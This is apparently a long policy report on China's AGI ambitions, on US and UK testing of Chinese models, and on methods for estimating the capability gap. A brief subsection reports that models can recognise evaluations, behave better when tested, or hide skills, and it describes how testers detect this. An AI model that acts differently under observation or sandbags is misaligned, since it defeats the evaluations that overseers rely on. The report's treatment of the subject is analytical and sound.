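The letter was nominally internal, but its heading also addresses anyone who cares about the future of AI, and a Chinese business outlet had the text the same day. Three days before the letter, the first group of early shareholders had become free to sell their shares. Zhipu's market value had passed HK$1 trillion in June, although in March the platform through which it sells access to its models was bringing in only about 1.7 billion yuan a year. Investors who pay several hundred times revenue are presumably hoping for something like AGI, and Tang had good reason to encourage them. He also wrote that AI must serve national strategy, which seems intended for officials.

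The company's later financial plans are better evidence. In September it said that about 60% of the net proceeds of a US$5 billion fundraising would go to its next models and the self-training system, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. Shareholders can compare that promise with the accounts, though it doesn't separate self-training from ordinary model development. By November, as Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reports, Tang was also warning that self-improving systems would create new risks for human oversight. (Such warnings can be sincere and still be good advertising, since a dangerous product must be a powerful one.)

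Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. Yao is a former OpenAI researcher, and his emphasis has varied with his audience. Sinica's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* (2026) translates his conversation at Tencent's cloud conference in June 2026, under a headline about making AI work in practical settings. In January, he had told other researchers at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit, that China had plenty of talent but perhaps too few people willing to take very risky bets, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). He added that researchers preferred problems already shown to be solvable, such as training a large language model, to open ones such as long-term memory.

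The January remark is probably the most useful of the three because it flattered no one in the audience. It suggests that a Chinese company could want AGI and still wait for an American company to work out how to build it.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has been unusually consistent about wanting to build AGI. He has said so publicly since at least 2024. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) reports that in 2025 he said DeepSeek was betting on three routes to AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that handle images and sound as well as text. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that a leaked transcript of a closed meeting with investors in May 2026 also showed him devoted to building AGI. The leak is stronger evidence than another interview would be, because he was speaking privately to investors who might well have preferred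 to hear about profits.

Liu Shengyu, one of his employees, caused a bigger stir with a personal blog post on 13 September 2026, parts of which ChinaTalk translated. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run a model efficiently, and he predicted that AI would probably match his work within a year. He felt he had to help build it anyway, because if he slacked off, other companies would still end his career. He argued that the best AI should be cheap and open to everyone, and said he had stayed at DeepSeek for that reason. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

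Liu was writing mainly for other engineers, but he also had the censors in mind and broke off a passage about communism, saying he was worried that it wouldn't get past them. The post drew overwhelming support on Chinese technology forums, though people who disagreed may have kept quiet. Media coverage was sympathetic, including in the state-owned outlet Yicai. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it. Liu assumes that somebody may soon control AGI and cares a great deal who it is, but there is no hint of a superintelligence plan at DeepSeek in the translated passages.

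Other engineers at leading Chinese laboratories sounded calmer that week, telling the Wall Street Journal that an existential threat seemed distant (republished in Mint, 2026). Their laboratories still trailed American ones by months or more, and they thought the technology was too immature to be that dangerous. They had little to gain by sounding alarmed to a foreign newspaper while their foreign ministry was dismissing American warnings as "fearmongering". But their explanation is plausible. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the paper that Americans may see more dangerous things because they are further ahead. If she is right, Chinese engineers will become more worried as their models improve, so analysts should ask them again after each new generation.

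Researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere described five stages of AI self-improvement in a September 2026 paper for their peers, *The Last AI Built by Humans*. CNA reports that in the first stage an AI system only carries out upgrades that human engineers have designed. It then starts to choose its own upgrades, and later decides what new information or experience it needs. In the last stage it keeps refining its methods of improvement. An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond one task and successor systems inherit it. The paper gives no timetable, and describing these stages is much easier than reaching them, but it does show that people at several major Chinese institutions are thinking in some detail about how AI could improve itself.

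jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they believe in AGI but not yet in artificial superintelligence. That fits the engineers who spoke to the Journal. It doesn't fit Tang or Wu, who both name superintelligence as the destination.

### What research papers can show

Research papers are a useful check on such talk, because writing them takes months of work. The most detailed public attempt to use them comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, or CSET. In 2023 William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources, and three colleagues tested whether China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine. Their method, slightly condensed, had six steps:

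1. They listed abilities that AI still lacked or that brain science might help with, and sorted them into twelve topics. These include memory, reasoning, robotics, artificial emotion and brain-like chips.
2. They wrote search terms in Chinese and English and tested the translations for authenticity. They ran the terms through journal databases and the internet and retrieved some 500 papers from 2018 to 2022.
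3. They threw out pure neuroscience and scored the rest. An expert's approval earned two points, while a high-ranking journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads earned one each. A paper with three points or more counted as "interesting", and about a third did.
4. They searched for other work by the authors of the interesting papers. This added about 130 papers and brought the total, after removals, to 506.
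5. They searched again by funding code, by the names of leading scientists, on the websites of research institutes and in English-language journals. After more pruning they had 850 papers on what they judged to be precursors of AGI.
6. They merged duplicate names, judged the quality of the work, and identified the leading people and institutions.

Authors were hardest to identify in the English-language papers. A name in Chinese characters usually identifies a person, but journals abroad print it in Latin letters and often shorten the given name to an initial, so Zhu Songchun becomes "Zhu, S." The team couldn't recover the characters for 30% of the first authors in these journals.

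The 850 papers have more than 2,000 authors, and those whose details the team recorded came from 370 Chinese institutions. The papers cover all twelve topics, and another 61 discuss AGI in general terms. An earlier CSET study named 20 organisations that seemed, from their public statements, to be working on AGI. Seventeen of them appear in the collection, averaging 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. CSET concluded that China's claims are genuine and "must be taken seriously".

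This is careful work, and anyone can inspect the data, but the data don't fully support the conclusion. The team left out thousands of papers on routine applications, such as drones and facial recognition, so the collection can't show how much of Chinese AI research aims at AGI. The team also didn't compare China with another country. Analysts call a sign an indicator if it is more likely when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. Papers on memory, reasoning and robotics are a weak indicator of a national push for AGI, because a search of American or British universities would surely turn up all twelve topics too.

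The comparison with the earlier list is also partly circular. In the fifth step the team looked for scientists whom CSET had already identified, and for studies on the websites of AI institutes, so organisations that CSET had noticed before would tend to have more papers.

The study also double-counts papers when it attributes 587 of them, or 70% of the collection, to five institutions in Beijing. That figure is the sum of the institutions' separate totals, so a paper with authors at two of them counts twice. This must happen often, because an average of 3.9 papers at 370 institutions makes about 1,440 entries for only 850 papers. Beijing may well lead, but the five institutions' true share is probably a good deal lower than 70%.

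The study's most serious weakness is its choice of topics. It looked for AI that imitates human thinking or the brain and did not focus specifically on large language models. The period it covered ended just as those models came to dominate the field. No company appears among the twelve most prolific institutions, and DeepSeek did not exist until 2023. State institutes publish a lot, partly because academics need publications, but companies now build China's best models. The two sometimes overlap, since Zhipu grew out of a university laboratory and Tang is still a professor at Tsinghua. The study also warned that countries don't share strategic research and that imitating human thought may not be the quickest route to AGI.

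### Labels and the watchboard

A search for 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI, can also return work on AI that is less able than a human. The words come in the order "general artificial intelligence", and in 2022 Hannas and his colleagues argued that this was a better translation than "artificial general intelligence". In the hundreds of documents they examined, the term meant more broadly capable AI, whether below, at or above human level. They gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as an example of the move from narrow to wide uses.

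A country can pursue general AI in that sense without considering superintelligence, and nearly every country with a technology industry now does. The 2023 study's summary uses "general AI" and "AGI" interchangeably, so people who read only the summary would probably take "general AI" to mean human-level AI.

Qian argues that Chinese laboratories may do work that Silicon Valley would recognise as a step towards AGI without calling it that, because they understand the term differently. A keyword search would miss this work but include a provincial business competition with AGI in its title.

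The 2022 paper also proposed a "watchboard" for continuously monitoring Chinese AI. The team built a database of people, institutions and research, starting with about 30 organisations, and a prototype that would let analysts record events and perhaps forecast them. The project covered mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI, and interfaces between brains and computers. An appendix lists indicators and keywords, and other researchers could add their own data.

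Continuous monitoring fixes some of the faults of a one-off count. It shows analysts changes, such as a laboratory switching its research from image recognition to self-improvement or a productive group that stops publishing, and these are usually easier to interpret than totals. But it takes a lot of labour, and CSET wrote in 2023 that it couldn't sustain such work alone and called for a national programme.

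### The Wuhan case

A case study can show what counting misses. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) uses news releases, government notices and institutes' websites to describe a different Chinese route to AGI. Many Chinese scientists doubt that language models alone will lead to AGI, and favour "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world or a close simulation of it.

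Two projects in the city of Wuhan follow this idea. In 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform to bring general AI into the city's industry. The next year a group led by Peking University founded an institute there to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people. It is meant to help officials predict the effects of policy and to watch for trouble, including by monitoring how crowds move. Its developers expect AI to become more general as it learns from this activity, and hope to extend the approach from Wuhan to the whole country.

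The case study shows that state institutes and the state's main science funder take embodied AGI seriously enough to pay for it. It is weaker evidence of a race, because a city that only wanted better factories and closer surveillance could have bought much the same things, and the AGI label would have helped with the funding. The scale is also modest. The city's AI Computing Center reached 400 petaflops (4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second) in September 2024 and was then serving 300 companies. Even if it ran nonstop and served nobody else, it would need about eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Embodied AI may need less computing power, as its developers would argue, but nobody has shown that it leads to AGI.

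The Wuhan platform's aim, 自主可控 AGI, is translated in the case study as "autonomously controllable AGI", which sounds like a claim about machines that control themselves. In Chinese policy, 自主可控 normally describes technology that is under China's own control and doesn't depend on foreign suppliers.

### Three readings of the same record

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in October 2025 that AGI had become central to Beijing's strategy. Its article traces the idea from the 2017 national AI plan through a 2018 Politburo session to the founding of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020. Beijing's city government published measures to promote AGI in 2023, Anhui province had a three-year plan for it, and Shanghai listed AGI's subfields in April 2025. The article dates AGI's entry into national industrial policy to a meeting at the industry ministry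 in June 2025 and the State Council's "AI+" plan that August. It describes frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy as parts of the same project.

The local evidence is real, but the national evidence is weaker. Jamestown calls Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 a "tacit endorsement" of AGI, which concedes that he didn't mention it. The industry ministry referred to general-purpose large models (通用大模型), but Qian points out that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions those separately from AGI, so the ministry's words aren't evidence of an AGI policy. Even the local evidence may be partly a matter of wording. High Capacity, a newsletter by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, finds that the city of Beijing's 2023 measures use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably. And if spreading ordinary AI counts as half of an AGI strategy, hardly any Chinese AI policy could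 count against the thesis. Jamestown also cites Wu's speech as a sign of what the Party-state believes, but the speech is weak evidence of that because he was speaking for Alibaba.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke took the opposite view in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in September 2025. They write that most influential policy advisers in China doubt AGI is imminent and think current methods are probably not enough to reach it. They also write that China's leaders hadn't made AGI a national priority, and that there was no sign of a major state investment like the Manhattan Project. They read the AI+ plan, which Jamestown cites in support of its own view, as a plan for getting businesses to use AI. The essay also notes that the government promotes open-weight models. This is some evidence against Jamestown's view, because a state that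 expected AGI to decide the contest with America would probably not encourage its companies to give their best models away.

The essay's argument is weaker for the companies and institutes building AI. It says that the race to AGI is between American companies, but by then DeepSeek's founder had been talking openly about building AGI for at least a year. It also doesn't explain why the state would create an institute for general AI and, in 2022, make it the host of a national key laboratory. Since then, the government has instructed officials in its Five-Year Plan to "explore pathways" towards AGI. The wording is cautious, and AGI is one of several research topics in the plan, but it is now harder to say that the central government has no interest in it.

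Much of the disagreement comes from treating China as one actor. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI. His newsletter nonetheless notes that many leading figures in Chinese AI companies talk openly about AGI. American Affairs likewise describes the comparison of AI to electricity as perhaps the most influential view in Chinese policy, though believers in embodied AGI have also influenced the Five-Year Plan. These claims are compatible, since a government can want better factories while some of its companies want superintelligence. Brookings (2026) overgeneralizes when it says that China's AI companies are "playing a different game". That may be true of many of them, but hardly of Zhipu, which announced in July that it would put AGI ahead of short-term revenue.

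The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* in August 2026. The paper considers four interpretations of China's conduct and concludes that the best description is a "messy and still-developing mix" of them all. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

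This mixed view is probably the closest of the three to the truth, and it fits both the Five-Year Plan and the split between companies and officials. It is also the hardest to disprove, because almost any new fact is compatible with a mixture. A government needs to know the proportions and whether they are changing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that AI is now by far the technology China's leaders care about most, but that they judge each new development without assuming that it leads to AGI. Leaders who think this way could change course quickly if a development impressed them enough. A small example came in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find security flaws automatically. The Journal reported that Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match the model, and in August Zhipu said it had done so.

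### Money, chips and staff

The dispute is about what people are willing to give up for AGI, so the most useful evidence is how they use scarce resources. The table lists signs that would point to a state drive for AGI rather than a policy of spreading useful AI.

| Resource | Sign of a state drive for AGI | Sign that applications come first |
|---|---|---|
| State money | Large, lasting grants to a few laboratories with no product to deliver | Subsidies and vouchers for the many companies that adopt AI |
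| Compute | The best chips reserved for training and automated research, even when paying customers have to wait | Public computing centres that rent capacity to whoever needs it |
| Staff | Leading researchers moved from companies into one programme | Researchers left to choose employers, many of them working on products |

Most of the public evidence about money is in the right-hand column. Provincial AGI competitions offered subsidies to winning projects that set up locally, and Chinese provinces attract almost any industry this way. A budget line for AGI would not settle the question by itself, because officials can put the label on projects they wanted anyway, so analysts would have to see what the money bought.

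How companies and governments use their compute is more revealing, especially in China, where advanced chips are scarce. A company short of chips has to choose between serving its customers and training a giant model. If Zhipu turned away paying customers to keep its self-training system running, it would be hard to dismiss Tang's letter as a pitch to shareholders. The Wuhan centre, with its 300 client companies, looks like a public utility. If officials removed those clients to make room for one laboratory's training run, Jamestown's case would be much stronger.

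Staffing figures are also evidence against a crash programme, at least for now. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and that leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. A small staff doesn't prove a lack of ambition, and DeepSeek may prefer to stay small. But the Chinese government could afford to pay researchers more if it thought AGI would determine the balance of power this century.

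If Beijing did start a superintelligence programme, it would need researchers, and the best candidates already have long publication records. If several of them left their companies and stopped publishing within a few months, that would be hard to hide from anyone tracking them.

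## Testing foreign models to learn what they can do

A foreign government can often learn what a Chinese model can do by running it, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight and their developers sell access to most of the rest. The main tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work, and the two sometimes test models together.

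### How a test works

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of the usual procedure. Zhipu (Z.ai) released the model in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It then repeated two tests whose results Zhipu had published and got the same results, so it could be fairly sure that a bad setup wasn't hurting the model's performance.

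Next they ran nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with checkable answers) in mathematics, science, software and hacking. The longer tasks require an agent program, which lets a model type commands, read the results and try again. On most of these, CAISI used the same agent program for every model and gave each the same allowance of text. It also tested several American models on the same benchmarks, with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, because testers can't tell whether a model can write an attack if it refuses to try. Nearly every score came with a margin of error.

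Testers use the word "elicitation" for the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Outsiders find it hard to judge how well a tester has done this, because a low score can result from poor elicitation or from the model's limited ability.

### What open weights allow

A tester without the weights has to send questions to the developer's servers, as any customer does. The developer can record the questions, which may spoil them for future tests. It can also change the model without notice, add filters or limit how fast a customer can send questions. It could recognise a government's account and serve it a weaker model.

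Testers who have the weights avoid all these problems. Their copy never changes, nobody else sees the questions, and they can repeat a test as often as their budget allows. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals or bring out skills that prompting misses, and study its internal activity while it runs. CAISI didn't go that far with GLM-5.2, and left in place the refusals Zhipu had trained into the model.

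Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, eleven days before it was due to publish the weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) between those dates. Because of how the model was hosted, the two institutes ran only some of their hacking tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, with a wider margin of error than in their estimates for other models.

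Running a large model takes a lot of hardware as well as the weights. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up uses 64 or more AI chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). The US government can afford that, but many smaller states and universities would struggle to.

Testers also can't count on getting a model's weights promptly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of its next model because of the cybersecurity risk. The wait between a model's announcement and the release of its weights is generally getting longer, increasingly for commercial reasons, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. If this continues, governments will have to rely on remote access in the first weeks after a launch, when ministers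 most want an answer.

### What CAISI has found

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The American models did better on nearly all of them, and Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the gaps were widest in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2025), says the evaluation also covered safeguards and how often the models repeated Communist Party narratives. That November, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models.

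CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, run in April 2026 and published on 1 May, attracted more argument. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table gives some scores for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for comparison.

| Benchmark | Task | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
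|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | Yes | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | Yes | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 44% | 42% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Yes | 32% | 39% | 71% |

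A politician could use this table to argue that China has caught up or that it is far behind, depending on the row. In mathematics, all three models score close to the maximum, so the benchmark can no longer tell them apart. The large gaps are in long tasks where a model has to act, check the result and correct itself.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, an American model from six months earlier. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older, even though it scored little more than half as much as GPT-5.5 (last row). American models probably improved at hacking so quickly in the spring of 2026 that even a large deficit represented only a few months of progress.

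Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, but not as well as its publicity suggested. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's published results, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time, on 19 of 35 benchmarks. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average and finished it in six or seven. In another test, K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

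That second test also shows how much the set-up can affect a score. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% in the first July report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later, a difference larger than the stated margin of error.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI's report on V4 Pro showed a widening gap, while the independent testing company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant one. It added that CAISI probably has a political agenda. That suspicion is reasonable because the Commerce Department also runs the chip export controls and would like to show that they work. But CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and a separate index from the research group Epoch AI also puts V4 Pro just below GPT-5. The claim that the gap is widening looks weaker, because CAISI's next report put a Chinese model six months behind, down from eight.

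Other tests give the same model a very different lag. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's main index and finds V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind. The two numbers may both be right, because they come from different sets of tasks. A government should ask which set is closer to what it fears.

### From scores to months

To say that a model is "eight months behind", analysts first have to combine many benchmarks into one scale. CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

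P = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, provided the tests overlap.

CAISI then scales the scores so that each 400-point gap represents a tenfold difference in the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. That 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is a considerable simplification for a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking.

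The Epoch Capabilities Index is a similar scale, on which GPT-5 has 150 points. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The simplest way to estimate a lag is to divide the gap by that speed:

lag in months = 12 × (gap in points) / (points gained per year)

A rival 7 points behind therefore trails by 12 × 7 / 14 = 6 months. If that gap is off by up to 3 points either way, the lag could be anywhere from 3.4 to 8.6 months. Errors of this size are normal. Epoch's 90% range for Kimi K3's score of 157.3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and the leading model's score is at least as uncertain.

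Another way to measure the lag is to find the date when the leader passed the rival's current level. The two methods agree for Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026, 5.2 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Dividing that gap by the rate of progress gives a lag of 4.4 months. American models had passed Kimi K3's score on 5 March, also 4.4 months before its release.

These measures don't always agree so closely. Epoch AI used the look-back method for every day from January to late May 2026 and found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. Requiring the open model to score higher would have raised the average to six months. The average gap in scores over the same period was 8 points, which comes to nearly seven months by division. A journalist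 could report any of these three figures from the same data.

The methods also react differently to a new leader. According to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. The division method therefore added more than four months to every rival's lag overnight, although none had slowed down. With the look-back method, the lag of a rival that releases nothing grows by one day each day.

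Percentages are worse than either, because they make large differences in capability look small. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in October at about 3%, the lowest on record. On Epoch's scale, Kimi K3 was also about 3% below Claude Fable 5 in July. But GPT-4, from early 2023, is only 22% below Claude Fable 5, even though it is much less capable.

### The gap in late 2026

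Estimates of the gap published in 2026 range from about three to eight months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports UK AISI's finding that the gap had shrunk from the six to ten months seen for most of 2025. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla's figure applies to models running on large servers. The best open model that fits on a single server is much further behind.

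The November figure for GLM-5.3 comes from Epoch, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The article also gives a widely circulated estimate of nine months, but that is a guess, rather than a measurement, of what would happen if American companies stopped Chinese companies from learning from their models.

*中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (Headtopics, 2026) summarises the most recent estimate, by the AI engineer Sebastian Raschka. He measures how far an open model lags by counting the days between a closed model first reaching its score and the developer publishing its weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind by this measure. Counting to 3 December instead gives 93 days, but only because another 29 days had passed.

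| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months |
| UK AISI, in NDTV | July 2026 | Leading Chinese open-weight and best closed models | 4 to 7 months |
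| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, in Headtopics | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and best closed models | 3 months |

Several of these compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are similar because nearly all the best open models are Chinese, but Raschka's list includes open models from Meta and Amazon, and Alibaba doesn't release the weights of some of its models. Dating models by the release of their weights also makes Chinese developers look slower than they are. Raschka lists Kimi K3 as 95 days behind, but customers could use it about eleven days before the planned release of its weights.

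Between April and November, Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its main index, adding some on which Chinese models do badly, such as one for making things up. So part of their sudden fall on the index may be due to the new tests. In April the best open models were 6 points behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By November Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, Tom's Hardware reported. Raschka avoids the change in tests by using a fixed version of another index from the same company, on which the two models score 337 and 368.

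Rankings can also mislead. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third place to ninth between July and mid-September. The model had not changed, but four American companies had released new ones.

Three to seven months is a fair summary of the gap between the best public American and Chinese models at the end of 2026. The American lead probably grew in the autumn, but the evidence is a few strong American releases, and a similar run of Chinese releases could reverse that growth.

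### Leaked questions and weak prompting

All of these figures rely on scores, which reflect ability only if the model hasn't already seen the questions. Developers train models on much of the internet, where many benchmarks appear with their answers. Testers call this problem contamination. A developer can also train for a test without seeing the exact questions. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that many laboratories, not only Chinese ones, buy training data aimed at the benchmarks where they trail, and that a good score can directly affect their share price.

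*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models are roughly 8 to 10 months behind on eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. This difference is what one would expect if their developers were training them for the public tests.

CAISI's results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. V4 Pro did badly on the private PortBench but even worse on the public hacking puzzles. Both consist of long practical tasks, and Chinese models may be weaker at those. To separate the two explanations, testers would have to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones and see whether scores drop.

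Weak elicitation causes the opposite error, making a model look less able than it is. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used Zhipu's recommended prompt, which has the model give its explanation, answer and confidence in a particular format. GLM-5.2 scored within about a point of GPT-5.5 with this prompt, but its own score was 5 to 10% lower without it. A tester who hadn't read Zhipu's instructions would have reported a much larger American lead in mathematics.

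CAISI used one agent program for every model on most of the longer tasks. This is fair in one sense, but a model may do better in the program its developer trained it to use. For intelligence purposes, the best score anyone can get from a rival's model is more useful than a score under equal conditions, because the rival's own engineers will use whatever setup works best. Ideally a government would report both.

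### Learning from another model's answers

Some models get part of their ability from other models through distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The Korea Times reported that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressively and deliberately distilling American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

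A hacker can use a distilled model's abilities as well as any other model's. But distillation makes the model weaker evidence of what the laboratory can do on its own. If a Chinese company is four months behind because it learns from each new American model, it might be further behind without them. It would also find it hard to take the lead this way, since it would run out of better models to copy.

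This matters for policy because the same four-month lag could indicate either a near-equal competitor or a dependent follower. Benchmarks can't show which. The best evidence would be how Chinese models progress once distillation becomes harder. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and if Chinese models fall steadily further behind over the following year, that would suggest dependence. But the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell the two effects apart.

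### Models that notice the test

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. This evaluation awareness is now common. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in almost every case, a pre-release version of one Anthropic model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Models that can detect when they are being tested are a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. Such a model may behave better than usual during a test, but it is less likely to get sums wrong. It might still hide a skill if it has learned that developers restrict models that show it, or if its developer trained it to do badly on certain questions. If the model's weights are open, testers can check for this by retraining their copy on a few examples of the skill. If its score then rises far more than so little training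 could explain, the model probably already had the skill.

### Unreleased models

Even perfect tests of public models would not show what a laboratory can do, because its best model may be unreleased. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by such a model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The three withdrawn preprints had a sign error. The mathematics benchmarks in CAISI's reports use school competition problems rather than research problems, and both Chinese and American models score above 90% on them. A tester who relied on these benchmarks shortly before OpenAI's release would have concluded that the two countries were about level in mathematics.

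Chinese laboratories have unreleased models too, so the question is which side holds its models back for longer. If both sides' delays are known, the correction is simple:

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − rival's delay

If the public lag is four months, and American companies keep a finished model for three months before releasing it while Chinese companies keep theirs for one, the true lag is six months. If the delays were reversed, it would be two. Epoch warns that its figures may understate the gap because leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models. That is probably right on average, because a company that is behind has more reason to release quickly. But a Chinese laboratory that achieved something extraordinary might well keep it secret, and a government would most want to know about that case.

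### The American end of the comparison

American officials can't calculate the true lag without knowing what American companies have, and the government doesn't automatically know. The companies clearly give CAISI some help, since it tested versions of their models without the safeguards that ordinary customers face. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release.

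Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) suggests that this may be less voluntary than it sounds. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to The Information, as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which companies were taking part or what the testers were looking for.

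Thirty days' notice is useful for preparing defences against a model that can hack, but less so for measuring a race. A company may use a model internally for months before it plans a release, and it may never release one it built for research. To compare the two countries' true positions, officials would need regular reports on the best internal models, including how much of their developers' AI research those models do.

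China's officials have a harder job in one respect, because the best American models are closed. Although they can require Chinese companies to submit services for a security assessment, their testers can only reach those American models through the developers' servers or by stealing the weights.

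## Estimating a rival's computing power

Compute is the easiest input to AI to observe from abroad. Outsiders cannot test a model that a laboratory keeps to itself, but they can look for signs of the chips that trained it, which had to be made, shipped, and supplied with electricity and cooling. A training method or a data set fits on a disk, whereas 20,000 advanced chips fill a large building and use as much electricity as a town. A handful of companies make nearly all such chips, and most of them publish sales figures for their shareholders.

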